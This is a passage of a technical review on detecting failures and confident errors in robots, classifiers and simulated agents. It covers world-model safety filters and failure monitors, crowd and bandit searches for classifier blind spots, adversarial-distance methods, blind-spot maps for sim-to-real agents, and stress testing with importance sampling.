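On a real arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded actions, half of which had originally ended in failure, and let each of four filters interrupt them, for a total of 480 runs:

| Condition | Failed throws rescued |
|---|---|
| Familiar throws | A significant number with every filter |
| Sudden, forceful jerk | Many with the new filter and UNISafe, few with the other two |
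| Observations ten steps old | At least twice as many with the new filter as with any other |

UNISafe could detect the jerk because the action was unfamiliar. Neither the simulated arm nor the real one was tested under changed physics, so the only evidence for that case comes from the car. The replays also can't reveal any tendency to stall, because the recorded actions continue regardless.

### Monitors for failing robots

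Other monitors watch a running robot for signs of failure without correcting its actions. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model only on successful runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in cables. They compared two scores, the residual and the spread that the model predicts for its next latent state. The predicted spread classified 92.0% of test runs correctly and the residual 87.9%. This is weak evidence that either score is better, because there were only 16 test runs and each score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Ward and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar input can produce a small residual by chance.

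The predicted spread had another advantage in one run they examined, where it rose before the robot dropped the cable. This can happen when a failure begins with unfamiliar movements under familiar physics.

Ward and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated block-pushing task with the friction halved or removed, and the predicted spread was generally higher than normal. Khan and Šiljak's ensemble missed a slippery floor in a similar task, but any of three differences between the studies could explain the different results. Ward and colleagues let a policy react to the sliding block, which could produce unusual movements, whereas Khan and Šiljak replayed identical actions. The monitor also uses a history of movements and keeps the highest smoothed score from the whole run. It flagged a recoloured block as well, so an alarm doesn't identify the kind of change.

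*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which also learns only from successes. It scores how unusual the robot's recent observations or planned actions are and compares the score with a conformal threshold that varies during the task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes passed, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Those figures use the best-performing scoring method in each setting, which engineers would not know in advance.

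Many of the monitor's alarms coincided with a visible event, such as a part slipping from the gripper or a hammer falling between two arms. The monitor detected these failures without needing examples of them, but too late to prevent them. On real robots with unfamiliar starting conditions, thresholds calibrated on familiar runs often flagged most of the successful attempts too. Recalibration helped but required successful runs in the new conditions.

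### Harmless surprises and changes of policy

A large residual means a prediction was wrong, but not necessarily that the physics changed. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) measured residuals on four simulated tasks after moving either the camera or the robot's starting position. Moving the camera produced larger residuals late in all four tasks (4.89 against 3.56 in one of them), even though it doesn't affect how objects move.

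Residuals can also grow because the robot behaves differently. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, took 192 recorded transitions from a real arm and calibrated a world model's prediction sets on a mixture weighted towards small movements. The sets were meant to contain 90% of outcomes, but they contained only 55.0% on a mixture weighted towards large movements. An alarm that fired whenever an outcome fell outside its set would therefore go off on 45% of steps instead of 10%, even though the arm, model and physics were unchanged.

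The remedy is to weight each calibration example by how much more often its state and action $x$ occur under the new policy:

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ describes the old policy and $q$ the new one. With weights estimated from data, coverage returned to 90.9%. The cost is precision, since a few heavily weighted examples now dominate and 500 of them are worth about 73. The correction also assumes that the rule from $x$ to the outcome has stayed the same. It repairs a threshold after covariate shift, and can't do so after the change in friction that the threshold was supposed to detect.

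### Working out what changed

The size of the residual can miss a real change in the physics. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, study faults that distort a robot's commands, such as a weak motor or a rotated axis. A weak motor moves the robot less, and the world model predicts small movements more accurately, so the fault can shrink the residual. For the weakest faults in each setting, residual size had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60.

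Their method, ACTUS, uses the residual's direction. It runs the frozen world model with slightly altered commands to find how each type of fault would move the prediction, then measures the residual along those directions. If a latent state has 100 dimensions, each with random error of variance 1, and a fault shifts the outcome by 3 in one direction, the squared residual rises from about 100 to 109. That increase is well within the squared residual's standard deviation of 14, but the shift measured along the fault's direction is three standard deviations.

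Once ACTUS detects a fault, it estimates the fault's size and adjusts the commands to cancel it. On a simulated block-pushing task, this raised the success rate from 65.0% to 86.2%, compared with 87.3% without a fault. On a real arm, the researchers rotated the base joint by 10 degrees, an offset the joint sensors did not register. A wrist camera showed a rotation of 10.1 degrees, and the correction cut the median reaching error from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres.

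Most of the simulated results pool 50 episodes with the same fault. On a harder task, a single robot running episodes in sequence obtained 86% of the possible gain within sixteen episodes. ACTUS also needs a list of fault types. For any change outside the list, it falls back on the weaker test, applied to the part of the residual that the listed faults don't explain. ACTUS is therefore more sensitive when an engineer anticipates the change, and trying to cover every change reduces that sensitivity.

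*Rapid motor adaptation* (RMA) identifies the new conditions without computing a residual. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in a simulator that varied friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. During training, the walking policy received a summary of these conditions as eight numbers. A second network learned to estimate those numbers from the last half-second of movements and commands, using the right answers supplied by the simulator. It then ran on the real robot without further training.

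In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes with this network, 52.1% without it, and 76.2% when it received the true conditions. With plastic on its feet, the real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts. In the attempt that Kumar and colleagues plot, the robot starts to slip, the estimates change, and it recovers its gait with higher torque.

The simulator contained many levels of friction, so a slippery surface was an anticipated change. The robot also handled some conditions absent from training, including mattresses and a 12-kilogram payload, twice the training maximum. The estimates only had to produce suitable movements, not describe the surface correctly. But the network has no output for "none of these conditions", so engineers would need a separate residual to detect when its estimate explains the robot's movements poorly.

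### Before the first outcome

All these methods must wait for evidence. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, shows how long the wait can be when a detector also has to avoid false alarms. Let $z_t$ be the number of standard deviations by which the model's latest prediction loss exceeds its recent average. The detector adds these up,

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-0.5),$$

and fires when $S_t$ exceeds 8. A loss that stays 2.5 standard deviations too high adds 2 per reading and triggers the alarm on the fifth. When Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later, with no false alarms before the change. A simulated robot can fall many times in that interval at no cost. Comparison with a recent average also makes the detector less suited to gradual wear, because the average can rise along with the loss.

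A residual can be computed only after an outcome is observed, so it cannot help prevent harm from the first action. Huriot and colleagues note that the first action should ideally be safe, because the filter has no history by which to judge its predictions. Cao and Bansal start with the radius at its cap, so the filter is most cautious before it has observed any outcomes. They derive that cap from errors under familiar conditions, so it may be too small for an unfamiliar world.

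Another option is to plan for bad outcomes from the start. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) study a robot that slides a fried egg off a spatula, where the result depends on an unseen amount of oil. Their planner assumes the worst outcome that is plausible under the world model, which cut failures on a real arm from 44% to 13%. The world model can represent such outcomes only if its training data contain them, and a simulator with one friction value supplies none. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) similarly plan within error bounds calibrated in advance. Their guarantee assumes that errors in use are exchangeable with the calibration errors.

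Some changes produce no residual even after the outcome is observed. If the encoder represents a street with an ambulance exactly like an empty one, the predicted and inferred states match. In ACTUS's test, a monitor that read only the joint sensors would have missed the offset that the camera revealed. The encoder in Cao and Bansal's filter receives the model's prediction along with the new images, so it could in principle pull its estimate towards a wrong prediction and shrink the residual.

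Slow actions reduce the damage possible while evidence accumulates. Cao and Bansal's hardware runs at 15 steps per second, so five misses take a third of a second. In that time, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 17 centimetres, while one moving at a tenth of that speed travels 1.7 centimetres.

A gentle first push can also serve as a test. A block released at speed $v$ on a floor with friction coefficient $\mu$ slides a distance $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity:

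| Speed at release | Slide at $\mu=0.5$ | Slide at $\mu=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 1 mm | 10 mm |
| 0.5 m/s | 25 mm | 255 mm |

If the edge of the table is 20 centimetres away, the fast push sends the block off the table, while the slow one leaves it on the table with an error of 9 millimetres. A camera accurate to 2 millimetres would detect that error, unlike one accurate to only 20. An even slower push would be safer but harder to learn from, because the error shrinks with the square of the speed.

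The robot must also be able to undo what it tries. It can push a block back or recover from a small slip, but it can't test a glass by dropping it. Gentle trials also reveal only changes that matter at low speed and light load. For example, a gripper with a worn pad may hold a light part but drop a heavy one.

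## Finding confident errors with human feedback

A robot can detect when its block overshoots, but many systems never observe whether they were right. If a filter passes a web page that contains hate speech, its later inputs won't reveal the mistake unless a person checks the page. Human review is slow and expensive, so these systems need a way to choose which cases people review.

### Paying people to fool a classifier

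*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) studied two classifiers that keep advertisements off pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech. If a classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, inspectors who check pages at random must read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it classified as harmless. They will also see about 1,000 harmless pages that it flagged.

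Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. A worker earned a cent for the basic task and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed. Workers earned the full bonus for a page that the classifier mislabelled with nearly 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one mislabelled with 75% confidence. They also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence.

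Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to arrive at this rule. In an earlier version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier took for hate speech, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages that it missed. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error, which let them reject irrelevant submissions immediately.

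For comparison, inspectors checked pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence scores, a standard method that finds more errors than random sampling. They found errors in 16% of pages for the adult-content classifier and 9% for the hate-speech classifier. Among the workers' submissions, the figures were just over 25% and 27%. A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors inspectors found were near the decision boundary.

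These percentages overstate how efficiently the workers found errors, because the system showed them the classifier's prediction before they submitted a page. They could try many pages and submit only the promising ones. A fair comparison of effort would also count the pages they discarded.

The errors also formed patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on the pages the workers had found, and it learned to tell the hateful pages from the harmless ones fairly well. It could not have done so if the errors were unrelated. The classifier was of little use on the errors that the inspectors had found. Some of the pattern may come from the workers' habits, since a worker who is paid for one page can look for others like it. But an algorithm needs errors to cluster if it is to do part of the searching.

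### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

Lakkaraju and colleagues ask the person only to label cases. Their method starts with unlabelled cases and a classifier that returns a label and a confidence for each. It needs no access to the classifier's workings or training data. Engineers choose a critical class for which false positives are harmful, and the method searches all the cases that the classifier assigned to that class with a confidence above 65%.

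The algorithm begins by dividing these cases into groups that a person could describe. A pattern-mining program lists candidate descriptions, such as "pale fur and drooping ears", and each description $q$ gets a cost:

$$g(q)=w_1F_{\text{in}}+w_2C_{\text{in}}+w_3L-w_4F_{\text{out}}-w_5C_{\text{out}}.$$

The term $F_{\text{in}}$ adds up the distances between the features of the cases that fit the description and their average, so it is small for a tight group. The term $F_{\text{out}}$ adds up their distances to the averages of all the other candidate groups, and it has a minus sign because separation is desirable. The terms $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ do the same for confidence scores, and $L$ counts the conditions in the description, which favours short ones. The weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ are adjustable. The algorithm then looks for the cheapest set of descriptions that covers every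 case:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_q f_q\,g(q)\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{q\text{ covers }x}f_q\ge 1\ \text{ for every case }x,\qquad f_q\in\{0,1\}.$$

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so the algorithm approximates it by repeatedly adding the description that covers the most new cases per unit of cost. The grouping assumes that if cases are similar and the classifier is similarly confident about them, it probably treats them in the same way, so an error on one makes errors on the others more likely.

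The next stage treats each group as one arm of a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has a limited number of plays. A play consists of drawing a random case from a group and asking the oracle for its true label. The utility of the play is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for the oracle's time. After one play in each group, the algorithm always chooses the group $i$ with the highest value of

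$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\sum_k n_k}{n_i}}.$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the average utility so far in group $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of plays there. The square root is large for rarely tried groups, so the algorithm queries promising groups more often but still queries the others.

Each play removes a case from its group, so older results become less informative about the cases that remain. The algorithm weights each past play by the number of cases now left in the group divided by the number left just after that play. After five plays in a group that started with ten cases, the first play has a weight of 5/9 and the latest has a weight of 1. The algorithm uses these weights to compute both $\bar u_i$ and $n_i$.

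Suppose a classifier has labelled a large set of photographs "cat" and the oracle has time for ten. Group A contains pale animals with drooping ears, B pale animals with pointed ears and C brown animals. The groups are big enough for the weights to stay near 1, and there is no charge for queries. The opening play in each group finds a dog in A and cats in B and C. The other seven queries might go like this:

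| Query | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Group chosen | Oracle's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 | A | Dog |
| 5 | 2.18 | 1.67 | 1.67 | A | Dog |
| 6 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.79 | A | Cat |
| 7 | 1.70 | 1.89 | 1.89 | C (tie with B) | Dog |
| 8 | 1.74 | 1.97 | 1.89 | B | Cat |
| 9 | 1.77 | 1.44 | 1.94 | C | Cat |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.48 | 1.54 | A | Dog |

Half of the queries went to group A, which supplied four of the five errors. The single cat in A at query 6 was enough to move the search to other groups for a while, and the search queried B again despite B's poor early results.

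Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known gaps in the training data. Two contained sentences about films, and the researchers removed subgroups from the training half of each. For the third, they trained a classifier on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. For the fourth, they trained a classifier on photographs of black dogs and non-black cats, so it was liable to mistake a white dog for a cat.

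The grouping concentrated the errors as intended. The entropy of their distribution over groups was 32% to 37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. The whole method had the lowest *regret*, the utility lost compared with an ideal strategy, on all four collections, beating random sampling and querying the least confident predictions. On the photographs, it soon shifted its queries from a group of white cats to white chihuahuas and brown dogs.

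The bandit also beat two baselines that queried the cases farthest from the training data. These baselines closely resemble the distance-based detectors, and they used training data that the bandit did not have. The bandit did better because it learned from each answer which unusual cases were also errors. But the researchers had created most of the errors by removing whole groups from the training data, which made the errors likely to cluster. The bandit also had a generous budget, enough to label a fifth of the cases under search.

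### Near-duplicates and cases outside the collection

A bandit that finds a group with many errors keeps sampling from it. When Bansal and Weld ran an ideal version on photographs of cats and dogs, most of the first five errors it found were similar tabby cats near a cage. They point out that a fixed reward per error gives a near-duplicate the same credit as the first sign of a new weakness. It also ignores how well the errors found show the extent of a weakness, and whether they lie in a region where many inputs fall.

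They propose a utility that rewards *coverage*. If $S$ is the set of errors found so far and $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence on case $x$, then

$$U=\sum_x c_x\,\max_{q\in S}\,e^{-d(x,q)/\sigma}.$$

Each case contributes according to its distance $d$ from the nearest known error, and $\sigma$ sets how far an error's influence reaches. Suppose there are 100 photographs of black cats and 20 of wet cats, all with a confidence of 0.9. Similarity, the exponential term, is 0.8 between two photographs of the same kind and 0 between photographs of different kinds. The first black cat that the oracle marks as an error adds about 72 to the utility. After that, a second black cat would add only 0.18, while a first wet cat would add about 15.

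Bansal and Weld's algorithm queries the case with the highest expected gain, using the classifier's uncertainty as its initial estimate of the chance of error. It achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit, and on average 61% of the coverage the same greedy approach would achieve if it were given the location of every error. The comparison favors Bansal and Weld's algorithm because the bandit was not designed to maximize coverage.

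Other evidence raises doubts about coverage as a goal. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) repeated the comparison on the same four collections. They found that querying the least confident predictions gave more coverage than the coverage algorithm on all four, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. The studies used different sample sizes and image classifiers, which might account for the conflict. Maurer and Bennette attribute their result to the coverage formula, which weights an error by its neighbours' confidence rather than its own. A search can therefore score well by finding many low-confidence errors close to confident predictions.

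Searching a fixed collection also misses errors that the collection doesn't contain. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) combine algorithmic search with workers' imagination. They first fit short rules that approximate when the classifier is confident. For film reviews, one rule might state that a review is positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". A worker then sees a review that fits the rule. If the review is actually negative, it is already an error. If not, the worker tries to rewrite it to be negative while still fitting the rule. For example, the worker could write "The best thing about this film is that it ends".

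On three text collections, this method achieved 32% to 69% more utility than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues. Errors already in the collection and errors written by workers each made up a substantial share of those found. Choosing rules with a bandit worked about as well as choosing them at random. The rules helped a great deal on two collections, but not on film reviews, where only about 61% of the cases that fitted a rule were confident positive predictions. Rewriting can reveal a weakness before it causes trouble, although some of the sentences workers invent may never occur in use.

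### Errors that the model's confidence already predicts

A classifier is *calibrated* if its accuracy matches its confidence. If a calibrated model makes 200 predictions with 90% confidence, about 20 should be wrong. A search that queries these 200 predictions and finds 20 errors does no better than random selection, yet the utility function of Lakkaraju and colleagues would count 20 unknown unknowns. The problem is worse with a confidence threshold of 65%, because a calibrated model errs on up to 35% of the predictions that just pass it.

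Maurer and Bennette raised this objection in 2018. They measure a search instead by its *standardized discovery ratio*, which they adapted from a statistic that compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk. For a set of queries $Q$ with confidences $\hat p_q$,

$$\mathrm{SDR}=\frac{\text{errors found in }Q}{\sum_{q\in Q}(1-\hat p_q)}.$$

In the example, 20 errors give a ratio of 1 and 50 give a ratio of 2.5. A ratio well above 1 means that the search found a region where the model is overconfident.

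The objection is right about the count, but a list of errors can contain information the count leaves out. Suppose the 20 errors are the only pale dogs among the 200 photographs. The model is then calibrated on average but wrong about every pale dog. If the engineers notice this and query only pale dogs from then on, the ratio for the new queries will be 10.

The ratio is also unstable where confidence is very high. At 99.9% confidence, 200 queries should yield 0.2 errors on average, so a single error gives a ratio of 5. Even a perfectly calibrated model would produce at least one error in about 18% of such searches.

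Maurer and Bennette's own search gives a reward of $\ln\frac{1}{1-c}$ for finding an error with confidence $c$, which is 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. It subtracts a penalty when the known errors lie far from the rest of the cases. A small statistical model, refitted after every answer, predicts where errors are likely. On photographs of cats and dogs, the median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On the two sets of film sentences, where overconfidence was greatest just above the threshold, all the methods did about equally well.

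Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, look for a sign of overconfidence that is available before anyone labels a case. Their search has four steps:

1. For each image, an automated attack finds a small change to the pixels that makes the classifier switch its label.
2. The size of the change is the average difference per pixel.
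3. A curve fitted to all the images gives the change that is typical at each level of confidence.
4. The oracle labels the images that fall farthest below the curve.

Suppose that images with 95% confidence typically need an average change of 4 brightness levels to flip the prediction, and one image needs only 1. Its *adversarial distance* is −3, so the oracle sees it early. A prediction that flips so easily may depend on a fragile feature, such as a pale background, that the confidence score doesn't reflect.

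Bennette and colleagues first calibrated each classifier on held-out data, so that any overconfidence would come from the new cases. On photographs of cats and dogs, their search found four times as many errors as expected after 20 queries and more than twice as many after 50. The older methods found about as many as expected. The first six errors were pale dogs, or dogs on pale backgrounds, that the classifier had labelled as cats. This pattern is consistent with its training data, which contained no black cats.

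Querying the least confident predictions found more errors in total than the search did, but the confidence scores had already predicted most of those errors. Random sampling is a fairer comparison because it drew images of similar confidence to the search, and it found fewer errors. Bennette and colleagues also found little difference in how widely the methods spread their queries, even for the coverage search. This suggests that rewarding variety may matter less in practice than Bansal and Weld expected.

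This version of the attack works only on images. In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) extend it to other numerical data by training a neural network to imitate the classifier's confidence and using that network to choose the changes. The ratio was about 2 for a classifier of speech sounds, higher for one of yeast proteins, and near 1 for a classifier of film sentences that was barely overconfident. They interpret the last result as a sign that the classifier is well behaved. However, a failed search could also produce a ratio near 1, and engineers would not know in advance how overconfident a model is.

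### Maps of blind spots for agents trained in simulation

An agent makes a sequence of decisions, and often several actions are acceptable, so checking for one correct label doesn't work. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead ask the oracle whether the agent's action is acceptable in the real state. Their goal is to map every simulated state to the probability that it is a blind spot. With this map, their simulated car, which could not register an ambulance, could still ask for help in risky states.

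The oracle sees the real state, but the agent can record the oracle's answer only under the simulated state, so one simulated state may collect contradictory labels. A single report of an unacceptable action makes the state a blind spot by definition, but no number of acceptable reports can rule one out. If one street in a hundred contains an ambulance, there is about a 60% chance that a sample of 50 streets contains none, in which case all 50 labels could be acceptable.

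The type of feedback also affects how strongly it indicates a blind spot. With *corrections*, the agent acts while the oracle watches and interrupts any unacceptable action. With *demonstrations*, the oracle performs the task and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. Demonstrations are probably easier to obtain, but a mismatch is weaker evidence of a blind spot because both actions might be acceptable. The oracle can review the mismatches afterwards to determine which of the agent's actions were unacceptable.

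Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a standard way to reconcile unreliable reports. The algorithm first guesses each state's true status by averaging its labels. It then uses these guesses to estimate how often each kind of label is wrong, revises the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For corrections, the researchers can set one of these error rates in advance, because a safe state never produces a report of an unacceptable action.

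A random forest, a collection of decision trees, then learns to predict blind spots from the features of the simulated state, including in states that the oracle never saw. Blind spots are rare, so the researchers repeat them in the training data to keep the forest from classifying every state as safe. They set the alarm threshold on held-out data so that the forest flags about as many states as expected from the training data.

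The forest helps only if what the agent misses occurs alongside something it does observe. For example, a car without a concept of ambulances might still detect large vehicles.

The tests used modified versions of two simple video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the version that represented the real world, some fruit on the right side of the screen was dangerous, and the agent could not tell it from ordinary fruit. In FlappyBird, the agent had learned to fly high and swoop through gaps between pipes. This was dangerous near some low copper pipes, but the agent could not observe what a pipe was made of. A second agent, trained in the modified game, served as the oracle.

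The table shows results with a lenient oracle, which flags only the more serious mistakes. The F1 score combines the share of blind spots that the map finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | Catcher: F1 on states the oracle never saw | FlappyBird: reward | FlappyBird: how often the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on randomly chosen states | 0.70 | – | – |
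| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations, every mismatch counted | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| None, never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the FlappyBird agent asked on 14% of its steps and recovered 58% of the reward it lost by never asking. In Catcher, verdicts on random states gave a better map than corrections or demonstrations, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider such verdicts unrealistic because a person would normally give feedback while the agent or the person performs the task.

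Reviewing the demonstrations made the labels more accurate, but the agent performed worse than if it had never asked for help. A skilled pilot descends early before a low copper pipe. The agent's plan to stay high is still acceptable at that point, so the review marks the state as safe. The pilot never enters the dangerous zone near the pipe, so nobody labels the states there. The agent then flies high into that zone without asking for help. Counting every mismatch between the agent's and pilot's actions as a blind spot avoided this by accident, because the agent asked for help early and followed the pilot's path.

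*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) presents the approach at greater length, again for agents whose state lacks features of the real world. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the helper is always right. Its method learns from demonstrations which features the person uses and the agent lacks, and models the blind spots of both before deciding who should act. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (MIT CSAIL) names work with autonomous cars and robots as the next step.

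### From games and photographs to a slippery floor

Human feedback has an advantage over a detector trained only on simulation, because nobody needs to anticipate the change. A person who sees a block slide off the table can report the push as unacceptable without having thought about friction beforehand. But a person can only report this after a real push on a slippery floor. If one push in a thousand happens on such a floor, observers need to watch about 3,000 random pushes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

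Targeted search could reduce that number, but it needs a collection of real cases to search. Photographs and reviews are easy to collect before a classifier makes any decisions about them. A robot has to make a push to find out what happens, so searching for physical errors can itself do damage. Engineers could ask people to judge proposed pushes in advance, but a person who sees only the same single frame as the robot has the same limit as any detector. The person would need extra information, for example from having seen someone mop the floor.

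Even reliable reports may not produce a useful map. If the robot's state is identical on both floors, one bad push on the slippery floor marks that state as a blind spot on both. The robot will then ask for help with the same push on ordinary floors, and if slippery floors account for one push in a thousand, 999 of every 1,000 requests will be unnecessary. The map can distinguish slippery floors only if they share something that the robot can observe. If they are all in one room and the robot records its location, it can learn to avoid that room, much as the Catcher agent could learn to be careful on the right-hand side of the screen.

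Recent studies of how to allocate limited human attention, such as those by Danesh and colleagues and by Bernardino and Aparicio, mostly start from the model's own uncertainty. This approach needs no labels to start, but it directs reviewers away from a slippery floor if disagreement drops there, as it did for Khan and Šiljak's robot. A bandit algorithm that tries every group at least once would still send a few queries there if someone had collected cases from that floor.

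## Finding confident errors by automated search in simulation

A simulated robot can push a block off the table a million times without breaking anything, and the simulator records where the block lands each time. This removes the main obstacles to having human reviewers search for physical errors, which requires real pushes for them to look at. The remaining problem is that a well-trained system may fail very rarely.

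### Why random testing finds so little

If a system fails on average once in 100,000 random trials, a run of 100,000 trials still has a 37% chance of containing no failures. With a failure rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. At 95% confidence, 100,000 trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 33,000.

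In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the humanoid's whole training. When they compared 50 versions of the controller, random testing recorded no falls for 36 of them, which left no basis for choosing among those 36.

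### Three things to search for

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur.

*Adaptive stress testing* addresses the second task. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The search controls the surroundings, such as the movements of other aircraft, and looks for the most probable sequence of states $s$ and disturbances $a$ that ends in the set of failures $E$:

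$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t}\ P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{such that}\quad s_t\in E.$$

Suppose a simulated car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. The pedestrian can make one sudden move with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or three mildly unusual moves, each with a probability of 1 in 20, or 1 in 8,000 together. The search should return the sudden move because it is more likely.

A reinforcement-learning program usually does the searching. It receives a higher reward for more likely disturbances and a penalty $\alpha$ if the episode ends without a failure. With logarithms of probabilities as rewards, the sudden move lowers the total by 6.9. If an uneventful crossing lowers it by 1 and $\alpha$ is only 5, avoiding a collision lowers it by just 6, so the program does better by never causing one. A larger penalty can make causing a collision the better choice, but the rewards still don't show a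 program that has never reached a collision where to look. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) describe this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Their version, based on an algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance, found collisions in pedestrian scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

*Importance sampling* addresses the third task. Testers draw cases from a distribution $q$ that favours dangerous ones, then correct for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in normal use and $c_i$ is 1 when trial $i$ fails, the estimated failure rate is

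$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Suppose that one push in 1,000 is a glancing hit, and that 1% of glancing hits fail while other pushes never do. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. If testers make half of 10,000 simulated pushes glancing, they should see about 50 failures. Weighting each failure by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, gives the correct rate. Testing 10,000 random pushes would probably find no failures.

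Uesato and colleagues used an agent's training history to predict which cases are dangerous. Earlier, weaker versions of an agent fail far more often than the finished one, and the training records already contain those failures. They trained a network on these records to estimate $f(x)$, the probability of failure from starting condition $x$. To find a failure, their search draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest $f$, and repeats. To estimate a failure rate, they sample starting conditions in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, which minimises the variance of the estimate if $f$ is accurate.

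In a driving simulator, random testing needed a median of 198 times as many episodes as the search to find a crash. For the humanoid the factor was 3,100, which cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. These results cover only two tasks and agents from 2018. The method also depends on weaker versions of the agent failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures, so a failure that appears only late in training would be hard to find.

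### Searching for errors that the detector misses

All these methods look for failures, whether or not an alarm goes off. For a detector's blind spots, the search needs a different target. Let $x$ describe a simulated trial, including the starting state, the actions and physical settings such as friction. Let $e(x)$ be the distance between the predicted outcome and the simulated one, $u(x)$ the detector's score and $\tau$ its alarm threshold. The search then solves

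$$\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ e(x)\quad\text{such that}\quad u(x)\le\tau,$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of trials that the engineers consider plausible. Suppose the threshold is 5.5 and the simulator has produced five pushes:

| Simulated push | Prediction error | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, training floor | 1 mm | 2 |
| Glancing, training floor | 30 mm | 8 |
| Very fast, training floor | 60 mm | 9 |
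| Straight, new lighting | 1 mm | 10 |
| Straight, slippery floor | 40 mm | 2 |

A search for the largest error finds the very fast push, and a search for novelty finds the new lighting. Only the constrained search finds the slippery floor. If we define failure by the same two conditions, adaptive stress testing would find the most likely silent error, and importance sampling would estimate how often silent errors occur.

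An optimiser will tend to find cases that score just under the threshold $\tau$, which a slightly more sensitive alarm would catch. Repeating the search with $\tau$ set to the median score on familiar cases would separate these marginal misses from errors to which the detector doesn't respond at all.

The simulator can compute $e(x)$ because it contains the true next state. It can also rewind and repeat the same push at twenty levels of friction. A deployed robot has only $u(x)$ before it acts, and afterwards it can measure the error only for the one push it made. Driving simulators also log rule violations automatically, as *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes, so nobody has to judge each run.

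Khan and Šiljak found silent errors in simulation by choosing the changes by hand. When an unseen shove moved the block 80 pixels, disagreement flagged 6% of rollouts and the prediction residual flagged 85%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. An automated search could look for more of these errors by varying the starting states and the actions together. Vakalis found that disagreement became a worse guide to error as either the states or the actions moved away from the training data.

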